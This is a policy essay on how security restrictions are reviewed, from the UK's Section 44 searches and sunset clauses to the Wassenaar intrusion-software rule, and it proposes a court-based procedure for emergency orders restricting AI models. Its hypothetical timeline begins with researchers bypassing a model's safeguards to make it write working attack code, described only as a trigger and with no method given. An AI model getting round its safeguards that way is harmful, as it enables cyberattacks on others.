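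The best example concerns Section 44 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which let police in designated areas search people without suspecting them of anything. Recorded searches rose from about 33,000 in 2004–05 to 117,000 in 2007–08. Lord Carlile, then the reviewer, thought the police should have the power but were using it far too much. He reported that none of the thousands of searches had related to a terrorism offence.

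He lacked a court's authority, and his criticism did not stop the searches. But in January 2010 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain, drawing on his reports to explain why the power was open to abuse. The judges would have struggled to gather that evidence themselves. Ministers suspended the use of the power against people on foot that July, and Parliament replaced it with a narrower one in 2012.

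### Do sunset clauses force a real decision?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless legislators renew it. Legislators often renew most of what is due to expire, although the deadline is meant to let them drop powers they no longer need once they know more about the danger. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 put expiry dates on 16 surveillance provisions. At the first real deadline, in 2006, Congress made 14 of them permanent and gave the other two new dates. Those two lapsed in 2020. Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974 in two days, then renewed or re-enacted it for 26 years before passing a permanent law.

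In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the legal scholar Emily Berman argued that expiry dates in American counterterrorism laws had mostly failed to prompt the serious reconsideration they were meant to. They can even help a stronger law pass, because a doubtful legislator may accept a broad power more readily if it seems temporary.

Renewal deadlines have cut back some security powers. Canada's Parliament let powers of preventive arrest and compelled questioning expire in 2007, by a vote of 159 to 124, although it brought them back in 2013. In Britain, police could hold a terrorism suspect for up to 28 days without charge, but Parliament had to renew that limit every year. In January 2011 a new government let it fall back to 14 days. Nobody had been held for more than 14 days since 2007, so ministers could see that the police were managing without the extra time.

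These are well-known cases, and a full count of security powers with expiry dates might look different. Texas provides a larger sample, from outside security. Since 1977 most of its agencies have faced abolition on a fixed date unless the legislature renews them, and a permanent staff investigates each agency first. Legislators have closed about 40 agencies and merged about 50 more, though most survive. The investigation probably matters as much as the date, because legislators who have learned nothing new by the deadline have little reason to change their minds.

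### How researchers changed the rule on intrusion software

The clearest success against a security control on research involved a rule on spyware exports that had a reasonable aim. Around 2012, activists and researchers showed that European companies were selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. In December 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 41 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to control these sales.

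Its members defined "intrusion software" as software that is designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's defences, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. They controlled the systems used to create, operate or deliver this software, and the technology for developing it. They exempted the software itself because controlling it would have covered any infected phone that its owner carried across a border.

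Security researchers saw that the last part could cover their reports to manufacturers. To prove that a flaw is serious, a researcher often writes a small program that exploits it and explains to the manufacturer how the program works. That explanation can count as technology for developing intrusion software, because the definition described only what the code did, and an honest researcher's code does much the same thing as a spy's.

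In May 2015 BIS published a draft rule to apply the control in the United States and gave the public 60 days to comment. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. BIS also planned to generally refuse licences for products that could exploit flaws unknown to the manufacturer. Under the deemed-export rule, an engineer in California might have needed a licence to discuss a flaw with a foreign colleague in the same office.

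BIS received more than 260 comments. Google wrote that it might need thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in many countries discuss flaws in emails, bug reports and meetings. Other companies argued that attackers would keep working while defenders waited for permission. That autumn, HP withdrew from a Tokyo hacking contest that awards researchers prizes for revealing flaws to manufacturers, because its lawyers found Japan's version of the control too difficult to comply with.

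The control's supporters also gained evidence during the comment period. In July 2015 someone hacked the Italian spyware company Hacking Team and published its files, which showed sales to governments with poor human rights records. The objectors mostly accepted that the abuse was real and argued about the control's wording.

By the end of July, BIS had said it would not put the draft into force and would write another. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to intervene. In early 2016 the Commerce Department agreed to seek changes to the international text itself, and the American delegation later brought in security researchers to help negotiate them. The other members refused most of the changes that year. In December 2017 the members agreed to exempt vulnerability disclosure and responses to cyberattacks from the control on technology, and to narrow the wording on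 software. BIS adopted the revised control, with further exceptions, in a rule that took effect in March 2022.

Researchers succeeded partly because BIS published a draft of the rule and asked for comments. The law did not require a draft, and BIS usually adopts Wassenaar changes without asking for comments first. Researchers could also describe specific, lawful work that the rule would stop, and people without a security clearance could see that they were right. Because the American rule was not yet in force, officials could abandon it without admitting that they had already harmed anyone or leaving a gap in an existing control. European researchers had a harder time because the EU had applied the original text since the end of 2014.

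The objectors also included some of the largest companies in the country. Even with their support, the correction took four years, and the United States had no specific control on intrusion tools for more than eight years after agreeing to one. People who worry mainly about spyware can fairly count that delay against the review.

### Does review make bad restrictions respectable?

Critics of these bodies argue that a reviewer who almost never rejects a restriction does harm, because officials can cite the approval as proof that it is sound. Before 2013, officials defended secret surveillance partly by pointing out that judges had authorised it. This year, supporters of Section 702 cited a report from an oversight board that had only one member.

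The more often a reviewer rejects unjustified restrictions, the more her approval should count. Suppose half the restrictions that reach her are justified and she approves all of those. If she also approves 90% of the unjustified ones, her approval raises the probability that a restriction is justified from 50% to only 53%. If she approves 20% of them, the probability rises to 83%.

The critics are therefore right about some reviewers, but the appeals panel regularly overrules agencies, and the surveillance court changes more than its refusals suggest. Abolishing a weak reviewer would also leave the restriction in place, and one fewer person outside the agency would see the evidence. It would be better to publish what the reviewer changed, so that outsiders can judge how much weight to give an approval. The American classification office's 2018 annual report instead shrank from 69 pages to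 12 and left out how often the panel had overruled agencies.

### What the successful reviews had in common

Five features help explain which reviews cut restrictions back. The reviewer could see the evidence, as the biosecurity advisers could when they reversed their advice on the bird flu papers. The reviewer did not answer to the agency that imposed the restriction. Someone had to decide by a fixed date, and the decision could change the outcome. The results became public, so other people could act on them.

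| Review | Sees the evidence | Independent of the agency | Deadline | Can change the outcome | Publishes results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals panel | Yes | Mostly | For agencies only | Yes | Yes |
| Automatic declassification | Yes | No, except on exemptions | 25 years | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight board | Yes | Until 2025 | No | No | Mostly |
| Surveillance court | What the government submits | Yes | Yes, orders expire | Yes | Partly, since 2015 |
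| British reviewer | Yes | Yes | For reports only | No | Yes |
| Comments on the 2015 draft rule | The text and their own work | Yes, but BIS decided | 60 days | No | Yes |

No review had all five features, and a missing one usually explains a review's main failure. The appeals panel has real power but no deadline of its own, so a good case can wait more than a decade. Lord Carlile had the evidence and could publish it, but the searches continued until a court ruled against them. The surveillance court had the power to stop the telephone programme but heard only one side.

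The researchers who opposed the draft rule on intrusion software changed more than most official reviewers have, although they had no formal power and saw no secret evidence. Congress and the technology companies backed their objections, and the rule's harm was visible without access to secrets. Objectors can't rely on these advantages when a restriction affects few people or the case for it is classified, so the reviewer needs formal power and access to the secret evidence.

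Independence is the hardest of the five to secure by statute. After the June ruling, Congress may no longer be able to protect members of an executive board from dismissal. Federal judges still have that protection. The appeals panel depends less on it because its members come from several agencies, but a president could still replace them or rewrite the order that created the panel.

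## What review procedure would suit controls on AI?

Recent proposals for AI controls would add some of what existing reviews lack, such as firm deadlines and outside experts. Most of these proposals leave a gap that another helps to fill.

### Five proposals

Vagle would write First Amendment protections into any system for licensing model weights, whether or not weights are speech. The *Freedman* safeguards are the obvious template, but courts may never require them. Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights mainly instruct machines. If judges agree, the protections will exist only if Congress enacts them. The protections would also need to cover access to a running model, which customers lost in June 2026.

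*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), the current version of the paper Scher supervised, examines which restrictions on dangerous AI would survive in court. A licensing system should have clear standards as well as the *Freedman* safeguards. The law should also define when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model, because the developer's right to a hearing may depend on that interest.

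Mark's larger worry is delay. White House review of a major rule can take 90 days before public comment and another 90 after it. If an agency wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions, the approval steps he lists add up to 268 days. He therefore wants Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this procedure. But security researchers used public comment to get the 2015 draft rule on intrusion software withdrawn. When a rule is urgent, officials could keep most of that benefit by issuing it at once and taking comments afterwards. MIRI, which published the paper, calls it a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise.

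Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director sets the classified test for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that nobody outside government can catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get early access to models.

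Liu accepts that this would take extra time and money. A bigger difficulty is that these centres depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be independent of the companies but only partly independent of the officials they were checking.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes rules for emergency orders. Before suspending public access to a model, officials would have to produce a written finding of broad, continuing harm and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. CAISI would test models, and BIS could restrict one only on the basis of a written CAISI finding. These are good rules, but 30 days is too long for a product already in use. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, so under these rules it could have begun and ended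 without approval from anyone outside the executive branch.

In the fifth proposal, Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, Khawam and Schnabel would have laboratories vet foreign employees according to how much damage each could do. For most, the laboratory would check only immigration status and official lists. Employees who query unreleased models, or test whether those models can help with weapons or hacking, would also answer questions about travel, money and contacts abroad. The few who can move model weights or disable safeguards would face something close to a government security clearance.

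Defence contractors and chip companies have used written "technology control plans" to manage foreign staff in roughly this way for decades. AI companies have a lot at stake because about 70% of leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad, according to a 2023 estimate that Khawam and Schnabel cite.

Chinese nationals are the hard case because the export rules make an exception for citizens of partner countries but not for them, and separate arms export rules generally deny them licences. Khawam and Schnabel accept that laboratories may have to exclude them from some weapons-related tests. They also suggest that the government do some of the vetting and give the company only a recommendation, partly because California law can entitle an employee to see an investigator's report. An employee could then lose her job over secret evidence that neither she nor her employer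 has seen, so she would need an independent person to examine it for her.

### What does a release add?

The Atlantic Council's test of "broad, ongoing harm" leaves open how much of the harm officials can attribute to the model they want to restrict. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, give a method for finding out. They call the quantity marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds to what people can already do with closed models or older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists their six steps:

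1. Specify the threat, including who would do what with the model.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the release.
3. Examine the existing defences.
4. Present evidence of how much risk the release adds.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Suppose attackers using existing tools succeed against one type of hospital computer 4% of the time, and a new model raises this to 5%. The model's marginal risk is one percentage point, and an official who cites the full 5% overstates it fivefold. If defenders also use the model to repair flaws and the rate instead falls to 3%, the release has made hospitals safer.

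When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method, they found too little research to measure the marginal risk of open models for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also found that researchers often disagreed because they had examined different steps of it. The paper shows what a claim of danger should contain, but it dates from March 2024 and models have become much better at hacking since, so it isn't evidence that today's models add little risk.

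The test can miss a large total increase in risk when companies release models in quick succession. If ten models each add one percentage point, the hospital's risk rises from 4% to 14%, although each release looks minor when compared only with the one before. Officials should therefore also report the increase since a fixed date, so that legislators can see how much the danger has grown and judge whether hospitals need better defences. That total alone would not justify blocking the tenth model, because if the first nine remain available, blocking it prevents only one point of the increase.

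### How the EU AI Act limits itself

The European Union's AI Act contains several exemptions that American controls lack. It does not cover AI built solely for scientific research, or research and testing before a product reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some documentation duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable general-purpose models.

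The law presumes that a model belongs in that category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no such risk. The Commission can reject that argument, and it can also put a smaller model in the category on its own initiative. The developer of a model added this way can request a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

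The Act directs the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, for example if training becomes more efficient. The European Parliament or the member governments can block a change or revoke the Commission's power to make changes. The Commission must also evaluate the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that.

Under these provisions, the threshold is a first guess that the developer can dispute and officials must keep up to date. The developer still bears the burden of proof, and no developer is publicly known to have persuaded the Commission to exempt its model. The Act also leaves national security to the member states. If a European government issued an order like the June letter on security grounds, the Act's limits would probably not help the company.

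The changes so far have mostly affected timing. According to a National Law Review article of July 2026, a law amending the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. No change to the 10²⁵ threshold is known, so the power to revise it has not yet narrowed what the Act covers.

Other countries offer little to copy when designing a review procedure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares rules for open models in the EU, the United States, China and Britain, and finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. It proposes tiers of openness based on a rigorous assessment of each model's risks.

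### Seven elements

A workable American procedure could combine the best parts of these proposals. It would apply when officials restrict a model's weights or access to a running model. Papers should keep the stronger protection that courts already give them against prior restraint.

| Element | Rule | Mechanism of expansion it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Written claim | Officials name the model, the likely attacker, the added harm and what would end the order | Broad terms and borrowed powers |
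| Public standard | Anyone can read the criteria; only details useful to an attacker go in a classified annex | Over-compliance; advantages for large companies |
| Opposing expert | A person with a security clearance, chosen by a court, tests the claim | Evidence that nobody can answer |
| Emergency order | It takes effect at once and lapses after seven days unless a judge confirms it | Officials' fear of blame |
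| Appeal | A higher court decides within 14 days and publishes its reading of the law | Borrowed powers |
| Expiry | A confirmed order lasts 30 days and needs new evidence for each renewal; a standard lasts one year | Outdated thresholds; slow removal |
| Yearly count | Officials report every restriction imposed, narrowed, lifted and still in force | Slow removal; agencies' interest in growing |

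A federal judge should confirm the order, because the president can't dismiss federal judges. But the surveillance court repeatedly renewed the telephone programme, which shows that a judge and a short deadline are not enough without an opposing expert. CAISI could still write the technical part of the claim, as the Atlantic Council proposes.

The seven-day limit works against officials' fear of blame because the order would end unless they acted, and a judge with life tenure would share responsibility for the decision.

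The judge should require less proof where a mistake would be permanent. If a company is about to publish the weights of a powerful model, officials should be able to get a 30-day hold by showing a plausible and specific danger. If customers are already using a model on the developer's computers, officials should have to show that it probably adds a serious danger.

The yearly count would show outsiders the rate at which AI controls are removed, which nobody can currently calculate. Officials should also report how many people each restriction affected and how long it lasted. Any count based on official notices would have omitted the June letter because nothing about it appeared in the Federal Register, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

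### An order like June's, day by day

Suppose that on a Friday (day 0) a company tells officials that its researchers can bypass the safeguards on a competitor's new model and make it write working attack code. That afternoon, CAISI describes the bypass, names the likely attackers and notes that nobody has yet tried the same requests on older models. Commerce signs an order, and the developer must comply that evening.

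The written claim must describe the order's real effect. If Commerce wants to exclude foreigners but the developer can't check nationality, it must describe a loss of access for everyone. Officials then have a reason to look for a narrower order, such as one that switches off the model's hacking abilities for everyone. They could also exempt organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Mondaq reports that in June such organisations didn't get Mythos 5 back until day 14.

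On day 1, the court chooses an expert from a list of people who already have clearances. The expert and the developer both receive the bypass report. By day 2, Commerce has sent its claim to the congressional committees.

From day 2 to day 5, the expert gives the same requests to models that are already on sale or free to download. The developer's engineers work on a repair and can send the expert their own results. On day 6 the judge holds a hearing, closed where necessary, and she decides by day 7.

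If the older models produce the same attack code, the new model adds little and the order ends on day 7. Anthropic said its own tests showed this in June, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council. If they were right, the procedure would have ended the order 11 days earlier.

If only the new model produces the code but the developer has fixed the bypass, the expert checks the repair and the order ends. If the developer has not fixed it, the judge confirms a restriction on the hacking abilities alone, and customers regain access to the rest of the model. The developer appeals the next day and receives a decision by day 22. The restriction lapses on day 37 unless Commerce brings new evidence.

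The timetable is tight but plausible, since Anthropic's engineers met Commerce officials on the third day of the actual shutdown. A written record would also have helped with an unresolved dispute. An unnamed White House official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", while other accounts say Anthropic cooperated before the launch. The judge could have asked what officials had requested and when.

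### Emergencies, leaks and experts

The order takes effect before anyone reviews it, so this procedure doesn't delay the first response to an emergency, which is the usual objection to review. But a justified order could lapse a week later because the tests were unfinished, and the judge should be able to grant one more week for that reason. Officials may start asking for the extra week every time, so the yearly count should include extensions.

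Each additional person who sees secret evidence could leak it. For a bypass like the one in June, the added risk is small, since another company discovered it and the developer needs the details to repair it. But the developer shouldn't see intelligence about a foreign military, and an expert who has seen it can't speak freely to the developer afterwards. The expert can still test whether the model does what officials fear, but the developer will have to rely on someone it can't instruct. This is less fair to the developer, but better than having nobody examine the evidence.

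Finding the experts may be the hardest practical problem. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) reports that the vast majority of American AI security specialists work outside government, and that hiring and clearance are too slow for a sudden crisis. The court would therefore need to recruit and clear people in advance. Twenty or thirty might be enough, judging by the two known cases involving models in 2026, though there may be others that officials haven't disclosed.

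Many of the best candidates work for the developers, but neither an Anthropic engineer nor an OpenAI engineer should judge an order against Anthropic. Universities, nonprofits and the research centres that Liu recommends are better places to look. The court should exclude anyone whose sponsor helped to make the claim, which would sometimes rule out centres that work for the Pentagon.

### Industry influence and old thresholds

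A procedure that lets companies object will be most useful to companies with good lawyers. It would help small developers if the court chose and paid for the expert, and if the standard were public. The judge should also know who reported the danger, because a competitor may gain from a shutdown even if its report is accurate.

Industry can also weaken a control that ought to exist. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exclusion of open models from the White House review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new trade group, the Little Tech Association. They were campaigning against possible restrictions on Chinese open models, and the article argues that the campaign's effect went beyond that aim. Officials should therefore have to give written reasons for exemptions as well as restrictions, because reviewers who see only complaints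 from restricted companies will not notice a dangerous model that was exempted.

A fixed threshold for training operations can become outdated by covering too many ordinary models or by missing small dangerous ones. An annual expiry date addresses both problems because officials must measure again before adopting the next threshold. To lower it, they should have to show that models below the old threshold have become dangerous. If they do nothing, the threshold expires, which is risky if the danger remains. A single 60-day extension would reduce that risk without keeping an old threshold in place for years.

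Measurements of foreign models can also help estimate how long a restriction on one American model could stay useful. According to the National Law Review article, CAISI found in May 2026 that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. It later judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. If the gap stays that size, an order against a single model will usually lose most of its value within a year, because foreign attackers will be able to download a similar model by then. Each renewal should therefore include a new comparison with the best available foreign models. The gap for one ability, such as hacking, could be longer or shorter than the overall gap.

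### Informal requests, and what Congress could do

Strict rules for orders would give officials a reason to make informal requests instead, such as their request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6. A company that expects to need the government's goodwill will often agree, and no judge will review the request. Officials should have to put any request to delay or limit a release in writing, let it lapse after 30 days and include it in the yearly count. A company could still agree for its own reasons, but the public would know how often officials made such requests.

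A president could adopt most of the procedure by executive order, but the next president could revoke it just as easily. Only Congress can give judges a role in export decisions, because the 2018 export law exempts those decisions from ordinary judicial review.

Congress has been more interested in reviewing decisions to allow than decisions to restrict. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences for sending chips to China, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. This second review could make officials still more cautious about granting licences.

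Mondaq's *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* describes a June draft bill by two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. The bill would override state laws on AI development for three years unless Congress renewed the provision. An expiry date like this one, which limits federal power over the states, could also be applied to federal controls on AI models.

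Democrats take control of both chambers in January with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. If President Trump vetoed a bill that restricted his own officials, and every member voted, its supporters would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him. Besides every Democrat, they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.
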